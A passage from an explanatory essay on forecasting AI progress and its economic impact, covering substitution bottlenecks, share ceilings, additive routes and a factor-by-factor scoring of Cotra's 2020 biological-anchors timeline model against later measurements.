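For a 10 per cent saving, the choice of method hardly matters. For a 99 per cent saving, the estimates differ almost sixfold.

Acemoglu's forecast multiplies the tasks' share by the percentage saving, as in the second column. The result is slightly lower than the formula's, even when tasks can't replace one another at all, so bottlenecks of this kind are no reason to think his arithmetic exaggerates the gain. Anthropic's first forecast added up logarithms, which corresponds to a σ of 1, so bottlenecks were a bigger problem for it, and Anthropic later adjusted for them.

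A forecaster who doesn't know σ but can estimate how the tasks' share of costs will change can use the average of the old and new shares in Hulten's theorem. In the table's second row, with σ at 0.5, the average share is about 7.4 per cent. Multiplying it by the logarithm of a fivefold cost reduction gives a gain of 12.6 per cent. The correct gain is 12.0 per cent, and the original share gives 17.5 per cent.

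### Weak links

Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desktops than they did in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times more productive. Somebody still has to decide what to calculate. He calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links".

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP:

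new GDP / old GDP = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of US GDP. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, infinitely productive software raises GDP by only 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which gives less than 1 per cent. They then suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at cognitive work worth a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, the formula gives a gain of 19 per cent, though they report 18 per cent. The gain is 50 per cent if σ is 0.5 and 238 per cent if it is 0.75.

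These gains are small partly because the formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed. If the people who did the cognitive work moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive as the people already doing them, the output of those tasks could rise by half. With σ at 0.3, the total gain would then be 78 per cent instead of 19. A reader who sees a low estimate of the value of "infinite" automation should check whether the forecast moves displaced workers to other tasks.

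The evidence that σ is below 1 is fairly good for past technologies. Computers' share of US business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computers easily replaced other inputs, their share should have risen as they became cheaper. Jones and Tonetti also cite estimates from 0.3 to 0.7 for substitution between capital and labour. They argue that these are upper limits for substitution between tasks, because they include the effect of firms giving more tasks to machines.

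In Jones and Tonetti's full model, where capital and labour can move between tasks, long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If machines improve as fast throughout the economy as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If even 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 per cent a year. If machines improve at a slower rate, based on the whole private business sector, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent above its previous trend.

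Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks and underestimates how general AI will be. The post forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest scenario of the version it discusses. Jones and Tonetti do allow for new ways of doing old tasks, such as a self-steering tractor replacing an ox and plough. So much of the disagreement is about how soon AI can do the tasks that are now weak links. A low σ matters much less if AI improves at all of them together.

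### Shares that can't exceed one

A share can grow by a steady percentage for decades, but it cannot pass 100 per cent. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT estimate what share of tasks in the US private business sector machines had taken over. The estimates were 33 per cent for 1950 and 81 per cent for 2023, a rise of 1.2 per cent a year. At that rate, the share would pass 100 per cent in about 2040 and reach 128 per cent in 2060.

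Jones and Tonetti avoid this by measuring how quickly the remainder shrinks. The share of tasks left to people fell from 67 to 19 per cent, or 1.7 per cent a year. The corresponding forecast is

share in year t = 1 − (1 − share today) × e^(−xt)

where x is the rate at which the remainder shrinks. With x at 0.017, machines do 90 per cent of tasks in 2060. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a similar formula for the share of AI research that AI can do, so that each doubling of the technology level removes the same fraction of the work that still needs humans. Both formulas rule out complete automation at any finite date, which a forecaster should treat as an assumption and not as a finding.

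When forecasting the adoption of a new technology, it is often better to multiply the odds than the share. Suppose 5 per cent of firms use an AI tool and the number doubles every year. After five years, the share would be 160 per cent. Doubling the odds each year instead, starting from 5:95, gives 63 per cent. Growth is nearly as fast at first and slows as fewer firms remain to adopt the tool. If only 60 per cent of firms could ever use it, applying the same method within that group gives 45 per cent of all firms.

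The same mistake can occur in a Monte Carlo simulation. If a forecaster's median for a share is 60 per cent and the range is a factor of 2 either way, about one in nine draws from a lognormal distribution will exceed 100 per cent. Drawing the logarithm of the odds from a normal distribution keeps every value between 0 and 100 per cent.

### Routes that should be added

When either of two inputs can produce a result without the other, their contributions add. Whitfill and Wu use addition for research labour:

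total researchers = human researchers + AI systems that do the work of one researcher

Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and AI that does the work of 100 more, and the AI's contribution doubles every year. Total research labour rises 9 per cent in the first year, from 1,100 to 1,200. After five years, the AI does the work of 3,200 people, and the total is 4,200.

A forecaster who extrapolates the first year's 9 per cent growth gets 1,700, less than half the correct figure. One who doubles the total every year gets 35,200, more than eight times the correct figure. No constant multiplier works, because the growth rate of a sum is the average of its parts' growth rates, weighted by their current size. As the AI's part becomes larger, the total grows faster.

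A forecast may need more than one operation. Jones and Tonetti add the output of machines and people within each task, because either can do it, and then combine the tasks with a CES function, because the economy needs all of them. Someone forecasting AI research could likewise add human and AI researchers and combine the total with compute for experiments.

### Testing a product with extreme values

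A forecaster can catch most of these mistakes by testing extreme values. First, the forecaster sets one factor to zero. This makes the whole product zero, but a company with no AI researchers can still make progress with its human ones. Next, the forecaster makes the factor a million times larger and leaves everything else unchanged. A million times as many researchers would not make progress a million times faster if they had to share the same chips. Finally, the forecaster extends every trend to the end of the forecast and checks whether any share passes 100 per cent.

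| Problem | Signs | What to use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs are complements | The result would level off if only one input kept growing; an input's share of spending falls as it gets cheaper | A CES function with σ below 1, or the smaller input if neither can replace the other |
| A share has a ceiling | The trend takes it above 100 per cent, or above the share that could ever be affected | A steadily shrinking remainder, or multiplied odds |
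| Separate routes lead to the result | The result would stay above zero if one route disappeared | A separate forecast for each route, then their sum |

For routes to an event, the forecaster has to combine the probabilities as described earlier instead of simply adding them.

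## Checking the forecast against what happened

The date a forecast predicts may be decades away, but we can measure its factors much sooner. Cotra's 2020 model put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050, and it also implied what the largest training run of 2025 would cost, how much computing power a dollar would buy by then, and how far algorithms would have improved.

### Scoring Cotra's model

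Cotra expected the largest run of 2025 to cost $1 billion. This looked like her boldest assumption, because it was a thousand times the 2020 figure in her model, which *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* gives as $1 million. She also assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that this would double every 2.5 years, reaching 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025. If the compute needed for a given performance also halved every 2.5 years, which is the middle of her range, algorithms would be four times as efficient by 2025.

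For comparison, training Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 got 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Growth of 49 per cent a year would raise that to about 9 × 10¹⁷ in 2025, so Grok 4 would have cost about $560 million. For algorithms, the table uses Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of a threefold improvement each year, which compounds to 243-fold over five years.

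| Factor | Cotra's forecast for 2025 | Later estimate | Estimate ÷ forecast | Log points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion | $560 million | 0.56 | −0.57 |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 9 × 10¹⁷ | 2.2 | 0.80 |
| Algorithmic efficiency since 2020 | 4 | 243 | 61 | 4.11 |
| Effective compute (FLOP) | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 76 | 4.33 |

The forecast was by far the most wrong about algorithms, which account for 95 per cent of the net error in log points. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective likewise finds that Cotra was close on spending and hardware but assumed algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, when the actual rate was 200 per cent.

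The scores for spending and hardware are less certain. The $560 million comes from dividing Grok 4's compute by an estimate of FLOP per dollar, so an error in the hardware row causes an opposite error in the spending row. A comment on *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025) gives the spending figure some separate support, citing an Epoch AI estimate of $400 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

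The algorithmic score also depends on what counts as an algorithmic gain. If many methods save more compute in larger runs, part of the 61-fold error comes from the interaction between algorithms and scale, which Cotra's formula left out. Effective compute would still have grown much faster than she expected.

### Why the algorithmic estimate was so low

Cotra relied mainly on one study, which had retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. By the end of that period, matching the performance of the 2012 model AlexNet took 44 times less compute, which means the compute needed halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, with a halving every two to three years.

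The later estimate is 1.10 log points a year, compared with 0.52 in the image-recognition study and about 0.28 in Cotra's forecast. Roughly 70 per cent of the shortfall came from the study and 30 per cent from her adjustment. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task with few large savings left to find, while many remained at the frontier of AI.

Under Cotra's assumptions, effective compute reaches about 8 × 10³⁵ FLOP in 2050. A rough calculation shows when it would reach that level at other rates of algorithmic progress, keeping her assumptions about spending and hardware. In the last column, algorithmic progress stops at a 100,000-fold gain, the highest limit she used.

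| Compute needed halves every | Basis | Year, no limit on algorithms | Year, 100,000-fold limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Slow end of Cotra's range | 2053 | 2053 |
| 2.5 years | Middle of her range | 2050 | 2050 |
| 16 months | Image recognition, unadjusted | 2041 | 2041 |
| 7.6 months | 3 times a year | 2034 | 2041 |

Astral Codex Ten says that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to what people expect now. That is plausible only if the correction also raises the limit. If the limit stays the same, doubling the rate of progress from the image-recognition figure to the later one does not change the date. Varying only the rate would therefore wrongly suggest that the faster rate hardly mattered.

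### Whether the sensitivity analysis gave a warning

Cotra did warn readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and that many of them would want to change her numbers. She gave a stronger warning about her estimates of hardware prices, which she called "most likely to be knowably mistaken", but those turned out to be fairly accurate.

The model's numbers did not reflect the warning. As *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) points out, the compute requirement had a distribution spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude, while spending, hardware and algorithms each followed a single path. The final distribution of dates therefore left out uncertainty about those three. Cotra did publish conservative and aggressive versions, and a spreadsheet that let readers change the inputs. Even so, according to Astral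 Codex Ten, her analysis gave less than a 10 per cent probability to dates as early as today's median.

Cotra could have used a wider range without doing new research. Her own discussion of algorithms includes both 16 months and 3 years, and switching from one to the other moves the forecast date by 12 years. The later estimate falls outside that range, but a 12-year difference would have been a good reason to spend more time on this input. She spent most of her time on the biological comparisons instead. Astral Codex Ten reports that removing all but the most plausible one barely changes the model's result.

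The 2022 critique also argued that Cotra's dates were too early. It gave an 80 per cent chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic, because the price of compute had recently been halving only every three to four years. Compute per dollar has since grown by 49 per cent a year, faster than the 32 per cent Cotra assumed. One commenter pointed out at the time that a wider distribution should also put more probability on early dates, including those before 2030.

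### Comparing forecasters on each factor

Scoring each factor separately can also show that a forecaster whose overall answer was worse did better on one input. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters answered questions similar to three of Cotra's inputs. Hadshar (2023) put their answers into Cotra's model in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

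| | Cotra, from 2025 | Superforecasters, from 2024 | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2 years | 8.4 years | 0.6 years |
| Compute per dollar doubles every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years |
| Compute needed halves every | 2 to 3 years | 1.6 years | 0.6 years |

With the superforecasters' inputs, the model's median moved from about 2050 to about 2090. Their forecast of slow growth in spending contributed most to the delay. They expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $61 million. They were closer than Cotra on algorithms, however, the factor she had most underestimated.

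The comparison is loose, because the tournament's questions covered image recognition and the retail price of chips, and the forecasts extend decades beyond the data. Some of the superforecasters' error came from faulty data on current chip prices. One team reported that five of its eight members had used such data, and many had taken it from an outdated Wikipedia article.

The table also shows why the good score for Cotra's spending forecast may not last. She was roughly right about the level in 2025, but she expected growth to slow to 1.4 times a year after that. If spending kept growing at 3.5 times a year, her forecast would fall behind by 0.91 log points a year on spending, faster than the 0.82 on algorithms. However, spending is also the factor most likely to run into a limit.

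Superforecasters may not have accepted Cotra's formula. Their inputs implied a 35 per cent chance that enough compute for transformative AI would be affordable by 2070, while their median direct estimate for transformative AI by then was 3.75 per cent. The compute could be available without anyone having built the AI, but a gap that large suggests they rejected part of the model. A low score for their inputs would therefore not show whether their direct estimate was wrong.

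### Separating new measurements from new judgments

In 2023, Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model that added the effect of AI on AI research. Astral Codex Ten says that putting Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's model gives a date of 2030. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* revises the same model and gets a similar date, but shows that measurements account for only part of the change.

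| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Effective compute grows about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold | Late 2034 |
| Required compute falls from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The growth rate is a measurement, though an uncertain one. The lower requirement rests on a judgment that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, which the update admits is hard to ground in data. It also keeps Davidson's assumption that going from 1 to 100 per cent takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute. Counting both changes as corrections to the old forecast would exaggerate how much anyone has learned from events. (The update's overall estimate is about 2030 because it also considers slower scenarios.)

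A forecaster may also revise a date because she has changed what she is forecasting. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. Her main stated reason was that AI might only need to automate AI research to transform the world, whereas she had previously imagined it doing nearly everything a remote worker can do. The ten-year change therefore doesn't measure how wrong her three growth factors had been.

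She also described social pressures on her estimates. A large change would make her earlier work look less reasonable, while most of her friends already expected transformative AI soon. If forecasters adjust inputs until the answer seems respectable, they may respond to a correction in one factor by adjusting another. Recording the factors before calculating the total makes these adjustments easier to detect.

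### Errors that offset each other

Cotra's forecast of physical compute for 2025 was 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on spending of $1 billion at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. This was 20 per cent below the compute used for Grok 4. The forecast was close because she overestimated spending by almost as much as she underestimated compute per dollar.

In 2022, Cotra decided that her starting value for compute per dollar was nearly ten times too low. A newer chip offered two to three times as much performance per dollar, large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price she had used, and developers were using about half of their chips' top speed instead of a third. Together, these changes raise the value by a factor of about 9.4. Carrying the higher value forward to 2025 and keeping the $1 billion in spending would have given 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than seven times too high. Cotra also became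 a little less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion by 2025.

The size of the two errors depends on how compute per dollar is defined. Hadshar used a different Epoch AI estimate from 2023, which was already higher than Cotra's revised figure for 2025. By that estimate, Grok 4 would have cost at most about $130 million, so Cotra's original spending figure was nearly eight times too high and her hardware figure was more than nine times too low. The errors still cancel, but neither figure looks accurate any more.

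Offsetting errors leave the forecast total correct as long as both trends continue. For example, if someone forecasts that compute will grow eightfold a year and algorithmic efficiency twofold, but each grows fourfold, the forecast and actual totals both grow sixteenfold a year.

| | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute per year | 8 × 2 = 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Total growth over three years | 4,096 | 4,096 |
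| Total growth over the next three years, if compute stops growing | 8 | 64 |

The overall forecast has been exactly right for three years. If a chip shortage then stops compute from growing while algorithms keep improving as before, the forecast will be wrong by a factor of 8 three years later, even if the forecaster correctly predicted the shortage. Checking compute and algorithms separately in the first year would have shown that the forecaster had the wrong growth rate for each.

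### Comparing the product with a direct trend

A forecaster can also extrapolate the result itself, without using factors. In 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* assumed that time horizons would keep doubling every 170 days. On that trend, in about four years AI would complete month-long tasks 80 per cent of the time. Four years is about 8.6 doublings, which implies a starting horizon of about 26 minutes if a month has 167 working hours.

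Multiplying the factors should give a forecast similar to the direct trend if the factors describe the same progress. Suppose compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 6-fold. If the time horizon rises with effective compute to the power 0.62, the value that follows from Ho, Denain and colleagues' equations, it doubles every 120 days, and the same gain takes 2.8 years instead of four. With Whitfill and colleagues' lower power of 0.45, it doubles every 165 days, which almost matches the direct trend.

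That match is not strong evidence for 0.45, because the calculation takes the growth in algorithms from one study and the power from another. Lower growth in algorithms could also close the gap. A direct trend can show that a product doesn't fit recent progress, but not which factor is wrong.

Direct trends can also change. Astral Codex Ten notes a bend in the time-horizon trend around 2024, when developers began having models use more compute while answering. Redwood Research had little confidence in its own four-year extrapolation, partly because growth in compute would probably slow towards the end of that period. A product of factors can represent such a slowdown explicitly.

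METR's time horizons have a more immediate limit, because the longest ones now exceed what its tasks can measure reliably. Suppose a set of tasks can measure horizons of up to 16 hours, and a new model scores "at least 16". This score refutes a forecast of 8 hours, but it is consistent with forecasts of both 20 and 100 hours. Treating the 16 as an exact value would make progress appear to stall. Forecasters can use the horizon at 80 per cent success for a while longer, because it is shorter than the one at 50 per cent, but it will eventually reach the same limit.

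Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so it doesn't depend on a single set of tasks. But its points are harder to interpret than hours of work, and its method can change. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a move to a Bayesian statistical model in November 2026. Anyone scoring an older forecast should recalculate both the starting value and the outcome with the same version of the index. Otherwise, a change in method could be mistaken for a change in AI capabilities.

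### Publishing a score

The AI Futures Project has published grades for its own predictions about 2025. Such grading works only if the predictions are specific enough. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* predicted that leading AI companies' revenue would grow 3- to 10-fold by the end of 2025, which anyone can check against company figures. It also predicted that AI would be able to automate very roughly 10 per cent of AI research tasks. Two honest graders could disagree about the second prediction, because there is no standard way to measure it.

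For a growing quantity, a useful score is the actual growth divided by the forecast growth, both measured in log points. If someone predicts tenfold growth in a year and the quantity grows fourfold, it has grown at 60 per cent of the predicted pace, although its final value is only 40 per cent of the forecast. The pace is easier than the final value to compare across quantities that grow at very different rates. Forecasters should choose the measure and the data source in advance, since they will be tempted to choose lenient ones later.

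### A checklist for someone else's product

The right-hand column applies each check to Cotra's 2020 model.

| What to check | Result for Cotra's model |
|---|---|
| **Definitions and units.** Do the units cancel, and what exactly does each factor include? | The units cancel. But compute per dollar assumed public rental prices and chips running at a third of their top speed, and revising those two choices changed it by a factor of almost 4. |
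| **Source and date.** Where does each number come from, and which years does it cover? | The algorithmic rate came mainly from six image-recognition models, the last from 2019. |
| **Ranges.** Does every uncertain factor have one, and does it include the published estimates? | Only the compute requirement had a full distribution. The algorithmic rate left out even the 16-month figure from its main source. |
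| **Correlations.** Which errors could move together, and does the forecast allow for it? | Cotra assumed less algorithmic progress for hypotheses with a low compute requirement. The growth rates were fixed, so the model couldn't represent correlations between them. |
| **Justification for the formula.** Why should these factors multiply, and what limits apply? | Effective compute has tracked progress fairly well so far, but the limit on algorithmic gains could hide the effect of a faster rate. |
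| **Break-even factor.** Which single change would reverse the conclusion, and is it plausible? | Without that limit, algorithms improving 2.8-fold a year would have moved the date from 2050 to 2035. Later estimates are higher than that. |
| **A second factorisation.** Does another way of splitting the same quantity give a similar answer? | Epoch AI's 2023 model set the compute requirement differently and used faster growth rates. Its median was 2029. |
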